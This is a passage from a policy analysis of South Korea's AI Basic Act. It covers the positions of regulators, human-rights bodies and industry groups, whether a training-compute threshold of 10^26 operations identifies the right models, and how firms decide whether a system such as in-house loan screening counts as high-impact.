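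The ministry and the human rights commission differ over why job seekers need protection. An amendment to the Act requires the government to let "AI-vulnerable groups" take part in making policy, and the ministry's May 2026 draft of the detailed rules included job seekers among them, according to Shin & Kim. They qualify because they may lack access to expensive, powerful AI services. The commission had wanted to protect job seekers from employers' use of AI.

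### Industry: broad categories and too much paperwork

The industry bodies that have written most about the Act are American or mainly represent foreign firms. In December 2025 BSA listed 44 members, none of them Korean. Its members include OpenAI, which could have duties on the compute track, and Workday, whose recruitment software could fall on the high-impact track. The Washington-based Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025) represents large technology companies such as Amazon, Google and Meta. ITIF is a think tank, not a trade body, but technology companies help fund it and it shares many of their positions.

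ITIF makes the most general case. It approves of the Act's national strategy and most of its industrial policy, but objects to the duties because it thinks they are based on the wrong measures. It argues that training compute shows how much a developer put into building a model, not what happens when people use it. A threshold that suits language models may miss powerful vision models, while a lower one would cover many harmless systems. Fine-tuning can make a model much more dangerous with almost no extra compute, and better chips and algorithms soon make any threshold out of date.

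ITIF has the same complaint about the high-impact duties. A firm can write a risk management plan, publish its main points and keep its records for five years while its system still treats people unfairly. ITIF wants each ministry to set measurable results for AI in its own sector and ask the Korea Research Institute of Standards and Science, the national measurement body, to design the tests. It also wants the AI safety institute under the ministry to examine systems already in use, track their failures and publish the findings.

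Article 34 requires the vendor of the hiring tool in the earlier example to document how it looks for bias. Under ITIF's proposal, the labour ministry might set a maximum gap between the pass rates of equally qualified men and women that the vendor would have to stay within. That could protect applicants better than good documentation, and the commission might even welcome it. But it would be hard to agree on who counts as equally qualified, and some harms to rights have no obvious measure.

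The proposal is less convincing for models regulated by training compute. If a model could help someone make a weapon, testing it after release is too late, particularly if the public can download it. Article 32 requires developers to look for such risks throughout the model's life cycle, including before release. Even if ITIF's criticism of the compute threshold is correct, its alternative may not be safe.

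CCIA concedes that the compute track's safety duties are not strict in themselves and match what the industry already does voluntarily, but it objects to how the threshold selects developers. It cites DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that it considers about as capable as models the law would cover, but that falls below the threshold because its developer used much less compute. CCIA argues that the rule would therefore fall mostly on American firms and spare their Korean and Chinese rivals, and that this could conflict with South Korea's commitments under World Trade Organization rules and its free trade agreement with the United States.

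The example is a good one, and it also counts against the commission's proposal. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the standard formula gives:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

That is a third of the threshold the commission wanted. The trade argument is weaker. The same number applies to everyone, and although a neutral rule can still discriminate in its effects, duties that CCIA says its members' industry already follows seem unlikely to cause a serious disadvantage.

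CCIA and BSA would both prefer to drop the compute test, but if it stays, they want the ministry to apply it to models instead of systems. CCIA also wants the ministry to exempt fine-tuned versions of a covered model and review the compute threshold periodically. BSA asked for a procedure that would let a developer show, with test results and other evidence, that its model posed no widespread and serious risk. The rule in force is arguably more generous to developers than BSA's proposal, because the developer makes the first judgement and needs to persuade the ministry only if officials disagree.

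BSA also argues in its letter that a compute threshold rests on the assumption that models trained with a lot of compute are automatically "high-impact". This confuses the compute track with the area-of-use track and overlooks the compute track's risk conditions, which BSA describes correctly in the same letter.

The industry bodies and their critics both want the firms that use AI to take on more of the duties. CCIA wants these firms to take the main responsibility for managing risk, assessing the system's effects and telling users about it, because they decide where and how people encounter it. BSA asked the ministry to delete the clause that treats a business operator using AI as having carried out measures the AI's developer took. It argued that no developer can do that work for the operator, because only the operator knows the real setting. Chang also wants more duties for firms that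 use AI, but for a different reason: so that somebody is answerable to the patient or the applicant. Many members of CCIA and BSA are developers and would have fewer duties if their customers had more. The ministry kept the clause to avoid regulating the same thing twice.

The commission and BSA took opposite positions on investigations. The draft decree listed situations in which the ministry could decline to investigate, and the commission wanted them deleted. BSA wanted more protection for firms, and asked the ministry to investigate only on reasonable grounds, never on a complaint alone, and to get a court's permission before inspecting premises. It worried that a single complaint could give officials access to a data centre and everything stored in it. That seems unlikely during the grace period, when the ministry is investigating only exceptional cases, but Article 40 will still apply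 after that period ends.

Firms also complain about uncertainty. Under the draft decree, the ministry could take 60 days to confirm whether a system was high-impact, and up to 90 in some cases. CCIA proposed a reply within 15 days for systems that were unlikely to qualify. It also wanted a safe harbour to protect firms from liability if they reasonably launched a product while waiting and the ministry later classified it as high-impact. The practical difference might be small, since a firm that breaches the high-impact duties usually faces only an order to comply at first.

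BSA's most ambitious request was to suspend Articles 31 to 36 altogether. It argued that a grace period for fines leaves the duties in force, so firms would still face investigations, demands for data, corrective orders and damage to their reputations. They would also have less than a month between the end of public comments and the start of the duties. This fairly described the plan at the time. The ministry refused to suspend the duties, but in January it extended the grace period to cover most investigations, which removed much of the immediate risk. The commission had argued in its September resolution that suspending the duties would also suspend the protection they give, and this argument applies equally to BSA's December request.

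Korean start-ups complain that compliance costs too much. Lee points out in the Stimson Center paper that the Act applies the same duties to firms of every size, and that start-ups seldom have a legal or compliance team. Nearly all the firms in one survey of AI start-ups said they were not ready, and one legislator proposed delaying the Act until January 2029. In response, the ministry points to the advice and money it has promised.

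Start-ups and ITIF have different interests in Article 17, which gives small and medium-sized firms priority in government support for AI. ITIF wants the Assembly to remove this priority, arguing that larger firms make most of the investment and can compete abroad. It would also increase penalties for systemic or repeated breaches rather than reduce all penalties.

ITIF also disagrees with the government about who should write the rules. It would take away the National AI Strategy Committee's power to press ministries to change their regulations, because it thinks the health ministry understands medical AI, and the transport ministry self-driving cars, better than any central body. But on 6 November 2026 Ha Jung-woo, the Committee's vice-chair, said the Committee would set a direction based on the AI Basic Act for every ministry to follow when it writes or amends its own laws, the *Electronic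 Times* reported. Ha wanted the rules to be consistent so that firms can predict them and the public can feel safe.

The ministry has refused many of the industry bodies' requests, including the suspension, the end of the compute threshold and the deletion of the clause on developers' measures. But it has done more to address industry's concerns than the commission's. CCIA asked for enforcement to be delayed by six months, or preferably a year, and firms got at least a year, although the ministry had announced a guidance period before CCIA wrote.

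### The charge that the law is largely symbolic

In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, Kyoungsic Min (2025) thinks that the government wrote the decree so that the law would have hardly any effect. Min leads the South Korean branch of the privacy association IAPP and works for VeraSafe, a privacy compliance firm. Writing about the September draft, Min argues that the ministry first delayed the consequences of breaking the law and then reduced the number of firms that had to comply with it.

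Min's main evidence of delay is the grace period, which the ministry's own documents described as having an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". Even after it ends, the maximum fine will be only 30 million won. To show that the ministry narrowed the law's reach, Min cites the decision not to add high-impact areas, a compute threshold ten times the European one, and the clause that lets firms rely on measures taken by their developers. Min also mentions the size thresholds that exempt most foreign firms from appointing a representative. Min concludes that real oversight will have to come from the Personal Information Protection Act, which has an experienced regulator with stronger powers.

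Min overstates some of this. Min calls the grace period "multi-year", but the ministry has promised at least one year. The clause on developers' measures does not free firms from human oversight or documentation. Min also treats the National AI Committee's new name, the National AI Strategy Committee, as a sign of a retreat from oversight, but a new name is weak evidence of that. The final rules do, however, keep all the features of the draft on which the argument mainly depends.

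Evidence from October 2026 supports Min's view. The National Information Society Agency, a public body that handles much of the work on high-impact AI for the ministry, has eight people on it, and all eight also have other duties, according to 최 (2026), in *고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직⋯NIA "증원 검토"*. The agency's plans put the share of this work at about 30 per cent. If that means 30 per cent of each person's time, it amounts to:

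8 × 0.3 = 2.4 full-time staff

for ten areas that include health care, energy, hiring and lending. Kim Sun-min, the legislator who obtained the figures, warned that the rules could remain a mere declaration without a dedicated team. The head of the agency said that it would consider hiring more people. The shortage is also a problem for ITIF's proposal, since testing how systems perform takes more staff and expertise than checking whether a firm has a plan.

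Min's alternative would work for some people, such as applicants rejected by a fully automated system, because privacy law gives them stronger rights than the AI Basic Act does. Privacy law is much less useful against a fault in the software that runs a water plant, or a model that helps someone plan a cyberattack, because those dangers do not come from misuse of personal data.

Min calls the law empty and the start-ups call it a burden, and weak enforcement can make both of them right. Careful firms, which need the law least, pay lawyers, keep records and appoint someone to oversee their systems, while a careless competitor can do nothing and risk, at worst, an order to comply.

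### Where the views part

Some of these demands have since reached the National Assembly, where legislators introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026 (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). Jeon Jong-deok's bill would add AI that strongly influences how employers assign and manage workers to the high-impact list, which might cover some of the surveillance that worried the critics. Kim Woo-young's would exempt simple edits, such as colour correction, from the labelling rules, as BSA had asked. Kim Sung-won's would let the government designate and manage models that pose a serious risk to national security or public safety. In early August, seven of the bills were before the science and ICT committee and the other two were still open for public comment.

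The ministry, the human rights commission and industry disagree partly because they weigh growth and rights differently, and no evidence will settle that. But they also make conflicting claims on three questions that can be examined more closely.

One disagreement is over the compute threshold. The ministry believes that 10^26 operations, together with extra conditions, identifies the few systems that need safety duties. The commission would set the threshold at 10^25, and the industry bodies doubt that any compute figure can identify those systems.

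The parties also disagree about whether "high-impact" is clear enough to apply. The ministry points to its criteria, examples and support desk. Firms say they still cannot tell whether they are covered, and mostly want a narrower category. According to Lee, the commission also complained that the decree was unclear, but it feared loopholes and wanted the ministry to name more high-impact uses.

The last question is how much the government should decide by decree. The ministry values being able to change the details quickly, within constitutional limits. Critics on both sides accuse it of going beyond the Act where the result hurts them. The commission objected that the decree created exceptions to investigations without authority from the Act, and CCIA objected that it made firms publish risk management details that the Act did not require them to disclose. Yet the commission also wanted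 the ministry to add high-impact areas by decree, and CCIA wanted the conditions for high-performance AI written into the decree instead of left to lower rules.

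## Whether a figure of 10^26 operations picks out the right models

The ministry has twice indicated that its safety rule for very large systems applied to no existing model. Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reported that when the ministry released its first drafts on 17 September 2025, no model in South Korea or abroad met the standard of 10^26 operations, though the government expected some to meet it soon. In January 2026, officials told Jie and other reporters more broadly that they believed no existing model met the criteria. Neither report names a model that officials had checked or gives a compute figure for one.

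### Models above the threshold

The ministry's September statement would have been right nine months earlier. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) found no known model above 10^26 operations as of the end of December 2024. By mid-2025 Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, had listed 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train. It gave figures for 25 of them, and two were above 10^26. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model to pass 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, seven months before the ministry's statement.

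| Model | Date | Estimated operations | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Training time, known hardware and company statements |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low-precision estimate |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative, with a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Chip-hours inferred from company statements |
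| Claude Mythos (Anthropic) | April 2026 | About 10^27 | Guess from the company's supply of chips |
| "Spud" (OpenAI) | In development in spring 2026 | About 10^27 | Guess from the company's supply of chips |

GPT-4.5 may also exceed 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses a rough figure of $200 million for the cost of the model's pre-training. At the price per operation that xAI paid for Grok 4, that would buy about 2 × 10^26 operations, three times the figure in the table.

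The estimates for the two Grok models would have to be badly wrong to rescue the September statement. Grok-3's would have to be more than four times too high. For Grok 4, Epoch AI estimates 246 million hours of work by H100 chips. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their advertised speed, as in the earlier examples, the total is:

246 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 0.4 × 10^15 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 operations.

To stay under the threshold, xAI would have had to run its chips at less than 12 per cent of their advertised speed, which is hard to believe of a company that spent about $490 million on the run. The number of hours is less certain, because Epoch AI worked it out from xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

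There is less evidence for 2026. In September, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known, although it estimates that compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The figures for Mythos and Spud are informed guesses. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculated that Mythos took around 10^27 operations. A commenter on the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* reached 1.3 × 10^27 by assuming that a company ran about 200,000 H100 chips, or the equivalent, for three months in 8-bit arithmetic. Both guesses are based on the number of chips the companies have, so neither is independent evidence for the other.

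Still, the leading companies could easily have passed 10^26 by then. In December 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month* (Jaeho Lee, 2025) estimated the capacity of the largest site then operating. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so that site could have done 10^26 in roughly a week. At least one company had probably used such a site for a run that long.

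### Whether the other conditions explain the difference

Article 32 covers a system only if it also uses the most advanced technology and poses a risk of widespread effects. Those conditions cannot explain the September statement, which was about the compute figure itself, unless the newspaper shortened a fuller answer.

They could explain the January one. Grok 4 had replaced Grok-3 within five months, and by January Grok 4 was half a year old. Officials may have thought that newer models had overtaken both. Some newer models had probably used less compute. Epoch AI concludes, for example, that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less than GPT-4.5. So the models known to be above the threshold may no longer have been the most advanced, and nobody outside the companies knew whether the most advanced ones were above it. However, nothing in Jie's account suggests that officials reasoned this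 way.

Missing disclosure is a simpler explanation. If the ministry counts a model only when its developer confirms the figure, it will find very few. Anthropic did volunteer information in March 2025, but only that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to a note on the blog of the programmer Simon Willison (2025). It added that future models would be much bigger.

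The ministry does not appear to have publicly treated any model as covered since January. This is weak evidence that Article 32 has not been applied, since a developer could file its documents without anyone announcing it. But 안 reports that the sponsors of an August 2026 bill on designating dangerous models complained that the current law had no adequate safety regime for such models. That complaint would be odd if Article 32 were already being applied.

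President Lee Jae-myung and the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, discussed Mythos at a ministry briefing on 16 July (서, 2026, *李대통령 "미토스 접근 막힌다고 보고 대비해야"⋯배경훈 "GPU 지원 있으면 미토스급 모델 개발"*). The United States had restricted exports of Mythos and then partly lifted the restriction, and the president worried that South Korea might lose access to it. 서 mentions no duties for Anthropic.

### How far Korean models are from either figure

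None of the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list was Korean. The supply of chips sets a rough ceiling on training compute in the national model project, in which the state supports Korean firms that build their own large models. Bae told the president in July that each participating firm was getting 753 Nvidia B200 chips, and that South Korea could match Mythos with about 10,000.

A B200 can do roughly 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and about twice as many in 8-bit. At 40 per cent of those speeds, the chips would need the following times to reach each figure:

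| Chips and arithmetic | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 753 chips, 16-bit | About 170 days | 4.7 years |
| 753 chips, 8-bit | About 85 days | 2.3 years |
| 10,000 chips, 16-bit | 13 days | About 130 days |
| 10,000 chips, 8-bit | 6 days | About 65 days |

A three-month run on 753 chips therefore comes to between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations, or 5 to 10 per cent of the Korean threshold. A firm could add chips of its own, but it would need at least ten times as many in total to reach 10^26 in the same period.

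The human rights commission's figure of 10^25 would thus be very close to the compute used in the national project, and whether a model crossed it would depend on the length of the training run. These firms are well below the ministry's figure for now, but that may soon change. In October 2026 the *Electronic Times* reported that the government had raised the project's goal to world-leading models, and wanted them to surpass the open models of the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Alibaba. If Bae gets 10,000 chips for one developer, that developer could pass 10^26 in about four months.

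A threshold of 10^25 would have added 23 foreign models to the two that Epoch AI's list puts above 10^26. Four of the 23 are Chinese, including ByteDance's Doubao-pro, while both models above 10^26 are American. CCIA's complaint that the rule falls mainly on American firms would therefore be weaker at 10^25. But many of the 23 were already old. GPT-4, for example, dates from 2023, and OpenAI could easily say that the model no longer used the most advanced technology.

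### The case for compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that training compute is the best measure for deciding which models a regulator should look at first. A developer can estimate it before training begins, from the planned size of the model and the amount of data, when it is too early to know what the model will be able to do or how many people will use it. More compute also tends to make a model's predictions more accurate, and more accurate models tend to be more capable. A developer that cuts compute to avoid the rule will therefore usually end up with a weaker model, which discourages evasion.

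Training compute also rises with spending, so a compute threshold can spare small firms. At Grok 4's price per operation, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $100 million, and one of 10^25 about $10 million. Hardly any start-up could spend $100 million on one run, but a well-funded one might spend $10 million.

That protection weakens as chips get cheaper. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models (10 in its low scenario, 80 in its high one) would have passed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, and 235 by 2030. It excluded versions made by further training an existing model, so a regulator that counted each version would find more. The Korean condition on advanced technology would keep the number down. In the same projection, only about 11 new models in 2030 use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run.

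Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for risk. They would use it as a filter to decide which models must be reported to the regulator and studied more closely, and that study would determine the precautions. South Korea also uses compute as a filter, but a developer that judges its model exempt files nothing. The EU is closer to Heim and Koessler's proposal because it makes developers notify the regulator first.

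### Reaching the same ability with less training

GPT-5 is a difficult case for any compute threshold. Epoch AI thinks it used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but outperformed it on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. OpenAI put more effort into the later stages of training, when developers teach a model to reason through a problem before answering. Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly 100 times more compute for pre-training than for everything after it. Epoch AI estimates that the newer methods achieve the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute.

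Suppose that a model needed 10^26 operations of pre-training and 10^24 of later training, just over the Korean threshold. With the newer methods, the total for the same performance would be:

10^25 + 10^24 = 1.1 × 10^25 operations.

The model's training compute has dropped from just above the ministry's figure to just above the commission's. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold reduction is a rough estimate and varies with the test. It also expected the effect to be temporary, because developers could not keep increasing the later training so quickly for much more than a year and would then need larger runs again. If the guesses about Mythos and Spud are right, developers have since returned to larger runs.

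The change does support one Korean choice, the decree's use of a cumulative total. Heim and Koessler recommended counting pre-training alone, partly because later training usually added only about 1 per cent. That advice is now outdated, and a cumulative total is more accurate.

A developer can also train a model with less compute and use more when it answers. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer can usually replace about 99 per cent of the training compute. Within limits, a model trained with 10^24 operations might then perform like one trained with 10^26, and the extra compute would not count toward the threshold. But the user needs that extra compute again for every answer, which makes this a poor route to large-scale misuse. The estimates also come from experiments designed for other purposes.

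Distillation may cut training compute by up to a factor of ten. Pistillo and Villalobos propose that regulators correct for this, so that a distilled model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could be treated as if it had used 2 × 10^26. The correction would cover a larger number of small but capable models, but a regulator would have to know that the developer had used distillation and how much compute it had saved.

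Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, raise the most serious doubt about the figure. According to commenters on *My picture of the present in AI*, GLM-5, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 744 billion parameters, with 40 billion active for each token. By the standard formula, it would reach 10^26 only after training on about 417 trillion tokens, 28 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. Even 10^25 would take 42 trillion. One commenter argues that Chinese developers choose such designs because they lack the compute to train models with more active parameters. If so, this shortage keeps their models below the Korean threshold without the developers trying to avoid it.

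Newer Chinese models may be closer to the threshold of 10^26 operations. The ministry has made open Chinese models the standard its national project must beat, yet its safety rule may well not apply to them. Assessment before release matters most for open models, because nobody can withdraw them afterwards.

Training compute can also overstate a model's capability. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth took an estimated 5.2 × 10^25 operations, more than twice as many as GPT-4, yet did not clearly outperform the best models from its competitors, according to Epoch AI. The Korean condition on advanced technology can exempt a large but mediocre model, but no condition brings in a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold.

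On this evidence, a threshold of 10^26 operations is reasonably good at catching the first model with a new ability but poor at catching later models that have it too. Mythos, which can find software vulnerabilities and plan intrusions at an expert's level, was probably trained with about ten times that much compute. A later model with the same skill might fall below the threshold, and its developer would then have no obligations under Article 32. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would catch some later models, but not DeepSeek-V3 and perhaps not GLM-5.

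### Nobody checks the figures

All of this assumes that the ministry can find out how much compute a developer used. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the American and European compute rules relied on developers' own reports, with no independent technical check. The Korean rule has the same weakness.

The ministry will rarely investigate during the grace period, and the firms most likely to exceed the threshold train their models abroad. A domestic representative can pass on documents, but Korean officials cannot easily inspect a data centre in Tennessee to check whether those documents are accurate.

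Outside estimates of training compute help only when a model is far from the threshold. If a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI infers the compute from test scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by a factor of more than four for DeepSeek-V2. An error by a factor of 2.2 could put a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations above 10^26. Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models, which now include most of the leading models. In September 2026 it began publishing estimates of the total compute that five large developers use (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026), but these totals do not show how much compute went into any one model.

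Ansari rates how soon regulators could use better checks. Cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses and for how long, so regulators could use billing records now to confirm a developer's count. These records would not cover a company like xAI, which trains in its own data centre, or one that divides a run among several providers. Software can recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy, but researchers have tested it only where nobody was trying to hide the training. Counters built into the chips would be more reliable, but they would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely.

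The ministry is best placed to check the developers in the national project, because it supplies their chips and could require the logs as a condition of support. Their models are also the least likely to be near 10^26 operations.

### Testing models or designating them one by one

A capability test measures the danger more directly than training compute does. If the worry is that a model can break into computer systems, a regulator could give the model that task and apply the safety duties if it succeeds, whatever its training compute. This would cover a distilled or open-weight model that the compute rule misses.

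But a model must be at least partly trained before it can be tested, and somebody has to decide which models to test. Heim and Koessler therefore conclude that tests work better as a second stage than as a first filter. Results can also go out of date. They cite estimates that improvements after the main training run can raise a model's performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would, so a model that passes in March may fail in September after its developer has added new tools. Testers also need access to the models. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with their developers, and Ansari points out that this works only while the developers continue to agree.

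Designation would let officials decide that a particular model needs safety duties, as the European Commission can for models below its threshold. They could consider test results, the number of users and whether the public can download the model. This is the most flexible of the three methods and the least predictable for firms. Officials also have to learn about a dangerous model before they can designate it. They may be slow or reluctant to designate a model if its developer is a foreign company whose products Korean firms depend on, or a Korean company that the state funds.

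The methods work better together. The ministry could require a short notice from every developer above 10^25 operations, test the models that look most capable, and keep the full duties for those that do badly on the tests or that officials designate. The commission would get its lower figure, and the ministry would still burden few firms. Developers would have to report their compute even when they believed their models were exempt, which would give the ministry the information it most obviously lacks. Even so, DeepSeek-V3 would come to the ministry's attention only through designation.

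A few disclosures would settle whether the ministry's statements were right. The ministry could publish a list of the models it considered in September 2025 and January 2026, with the compute it assumed for each and the condition each one failed to meet. xAI could settle the largest case by releasing the chip logs for Grok-3 and Grok 4.

Whether 10^26 is the right figure is harder to answer because it depends on how much training compute models have when dangerous abilities first appear. Researchers would need to run the same tests, for skills such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to make weapons, on models trained with about 10^24 to 10^27 operations, with separate totals for pre-training, later training and synthetic data. They would have to allow each model the same amount of compute per answer and repeat the tests as training methods improved. If models below 10^26 regularly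 matched the first dangerous ones within a few months, the case for the ministry's figure would be weak. If models below 10^25 did too, the case for the commission's figure would also be weak.

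## Whether firms can tell which systems are high-impact

Developers can calculate training compute, but deciding whether a system is high-impact takes judgement. A firm has to decide whether its system belongs to one of the ten listed areas and could significantly affect people, and the Act does not define "significantly". Firms have had to do this since January 2026, and the ministry's figures suggest that many find it difficult.

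### What firms have asked the ministry

By late September 2026 the ministry's support desk had received 461 online consultations, according to the *Electronic Times* article *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (조, 2026). Of these, 117 (25 per cent) were about whether a system was high-impact, the second most common topic after the transparency duties, which accounted for 212 (46 per cent).

Transparency predictably came first, since any firm with a chatbot or an image generator has to deal with notices and labels. In January, officials said that no service in South Korea counted as high-impact. If that had been obvious to firms, they would have asked few of the 117 questions about high-impact systems.

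But the figure counts consultations, not firms, and one company may have asked several times. It also doesn't measure how hard the questions were. Someone who asked about a spelling checker may have quickly had a clear answer. The figures show that doubt is common among firms that take the law seriously enough to ask, but not how many systems are borderline.

Formal confirmations under Article 33 would be better evidence, because the ministry has to decide whether a real system meets its criteria. The ministry does not appear to have published how many firms have requested confirmation or what it decided on any request. Even twenty anonymized decisions with reasons would help other firms more than another list of factors, because a firm could compare its own product with the systems in those decisions.

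Some firms may also struggle to apply under Article 33. A request must include an overview of the training data, which a firm that bought its AI may not have, and developers only have to make an effort to cooperate. *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (박동해, 2026) reports that the Federation of Korean Industries (FKI), which represents large companies, sent the ministry 19 proposals in October 2026. One would require developers to give business customers their plans for risk management, explanation and user protection. The explanation plan covers the training data, so this change would also help firms make Article 33 requests.

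### The survey of 101 start-ups

The figure that critics quote most often comes from a survey of 101 AI start-ups. Startup Alliance, a Korean body that supports start-ups, published it on 3 December 2025, seven weeks before the law's duties began. Asia Business Daily's *98% of AI Startups "Unprepared for AI Basic Act"* reports that only 2 per cent of the firms had a plan for the law and were acting on it. Another 48.5 per cent did not know the details and had not prepared, and the same share knew of the law but had not prepared enough.

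Startup Alliance also asked which provision would restrict them most:

| Provision | Share of firms | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Certification of reliability and safety | 27.7% | 28 |
| Transparency about datasets | 23.8% | 24 |
| Designating, registering and verifying high-risk AI | 17.8% | 18 |
| Labelling generative AI output | 15.8% | 16 |

When the firms explained why a provision was a burden, they most often blamed unclear standards, including the criteria for high-impact AI. However, the option about high-risk AI does not describe the Act well, because the Act does not require operators to register high-impact systems, and asking the ministry to confirm a system's status is optional. Some of the 18 firms may have been worried about a duty that the Act does not impose.

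The small sample matters little for the main result. If the 101 firms were a random sample of Korean AI start-ups, the true share with a working plan would very probably be below 7 per cent. A larger problem is that the sample may not have been random, since firms that worry about a law are more likely to answer questions about it.

It is also unclear when the firms were surveyed. For an earlier report on government AI policy, Startup Alliance questioned 101 AI start-ups online between 10 and 19 September 2025. Both reports cover 101 firms, so they may use the same group. If they do, most of the firms probably answered before the ministry released its draft notices and guidelines on 17 September, and could hardly have known what to prepare.

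The survey was also about preparation rather than the ability to classify a system. A start-up that makes a photo editor could have no compliance plan and still know that its product is not high-impact. Nobody seems to have tested this ability directly, for example by giving a group of firms the same 20 descriptions of AI systems, asking which were high-impact, and measuring how often their answers agreed with each other and with the ministry's.

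Even so, a roundtable at the National Assembly discussed the result in January 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ahead of the World's First AI Framework Act*, and Lee's Stimson Center paper cited it in July. By then it was a poor guide to how firms were coping, because the ministry had since issued its final decree and guidelines.

### The bank that builds its own AI

Cases that lawyers cannot settle by reading the law are better evidence that it is unclear. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, presented several at a forum in Seoul on 16 November 2026, according to 김 (2026) in the ZDNet Korea article *어디까지 고영향 AI인가*.

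In Kang's main example, a financial company such as a bank develops its own AI and uses it to screen loan applications. The Act names lending as a sensitive use, and a refusal can seriously affect someone's life, so the system could easily meet both steps of the test for high-impact AI. But the bank might say that it provides customers with loans and uses the AI only internally.

The Act's definitions give this argument some support. A business counts as a developer only if it provides its AI to others, and as an AI-using business operator only if it uses AI that another business has provided. The bank does neither, so on this reading it has none of the high-impact duties and does not have to tell applicants about the AI. Kang says the wording allows this reading, but does not say the reading is correct. Kang also points out that applicants who do not know that AI assessed them cannot challenge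 the result or seek redress.

There are good arguments that a bank is an operator even if it writes its own loan-screening software. The duty to review a system in advance applies to AI itself and to products and services that use it, and a loan that AI approves is arguably such a service. It would also be odd for the Assembly to single out loan screening and then let lenders avoid the duties by writing their own software. But the duty to review binds only operators, so it cannot settle whether the bank is one. A court would have to choose between the Act's purpose and its definitions, and courts tend to give a narrow reading to laws that impose burdens and penalties.

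Under the literal reading, duties also differ oddly between banks with identical software, depending on who wrote it. If a bank buys the software from a vendor, at least the vendor has duties as a developer. If the bank's own staff write it, perhaps nobody has those duties. If a technology company in the same corporate group writes it, that company may be "providing" AI to the bank, because it is a separate legal person.

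The FKI also raised the problem of corporate groups. It asked the ministry to treat in-house AI differently from services for outside customers, and to count sharing between affiliates as internal use if the firms meet security and management conditions. But it asked for the separate treatment only for in-house AI that is not high-impact, so its proposal would not help the bank, and Kang could probably accept it.

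An easy case is a company whose employees use generative AI to summarise internal documents. Lee Kwang-wook, a lawyer, writes in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (2026) that this use alone does not make the company an AI-using business operator. The summaries aren't used to make decisions about anyone outside the company, whereas the bank's software decides whether an applicant gets a loan. A rule based on that difference would serve the Act's purpose better than one based on who wrote the software or where it runs.

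The bank may also be able to argue that its scoring tool is not an "AI system" under the Act. 조 reports calls to clarify that term before defining high-impact AI more clearly. Lenders have long used scorecards, which add up fixed points for income, debts and past payments. The Act's definition requires some autonomy and adaptability, and a formula that never changes may have neither. A scorecard that the bank refits every month by machine learning is much closer to the definition, even if applicants would notice no difference.

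### Insurance, investment and personnel decisions

Kang's examples all concern one of the ten areas, judgments with a significant effect on a person's rights and obligations. Some of the others are easier to apply. A Korean law office's guide, *How to Screen for High-Impact AI in Korea*, turns the list into plain questions. One is whether AI affects safety or quality decisions in producing drinking water, which a waterworks engineer could probably answer at once.

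That item is difficult partly because a firm has to assess significance twice. A judgment falls within the area only if it significantly affects the person's rights and obligations, which include ordinary contractual ones. The system is high-impact only if it also has the potential to significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights, which are constitutional. A decision can easily meet the first standard without meeting the second, stricter one.

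Kang asks whether the item covers insurance pricing, automated investing and personnel work other than hiring. The most likely answers differ within each of these fields:

| What the AI does | In the listed area? | Potentially significant effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses people life insurance | Probably | Yes |
| Sets each customer's insurance premium | Arguable | Depends on the amount and the alternatives |
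| Buys and sells shares with a client's savings | Doubtful | Possible, if the client could lose a great deal |
| Chooses which employees to promote or dismiss | Probably | Yes |
| Plans next week's shifts | Doubtful | Usually not |

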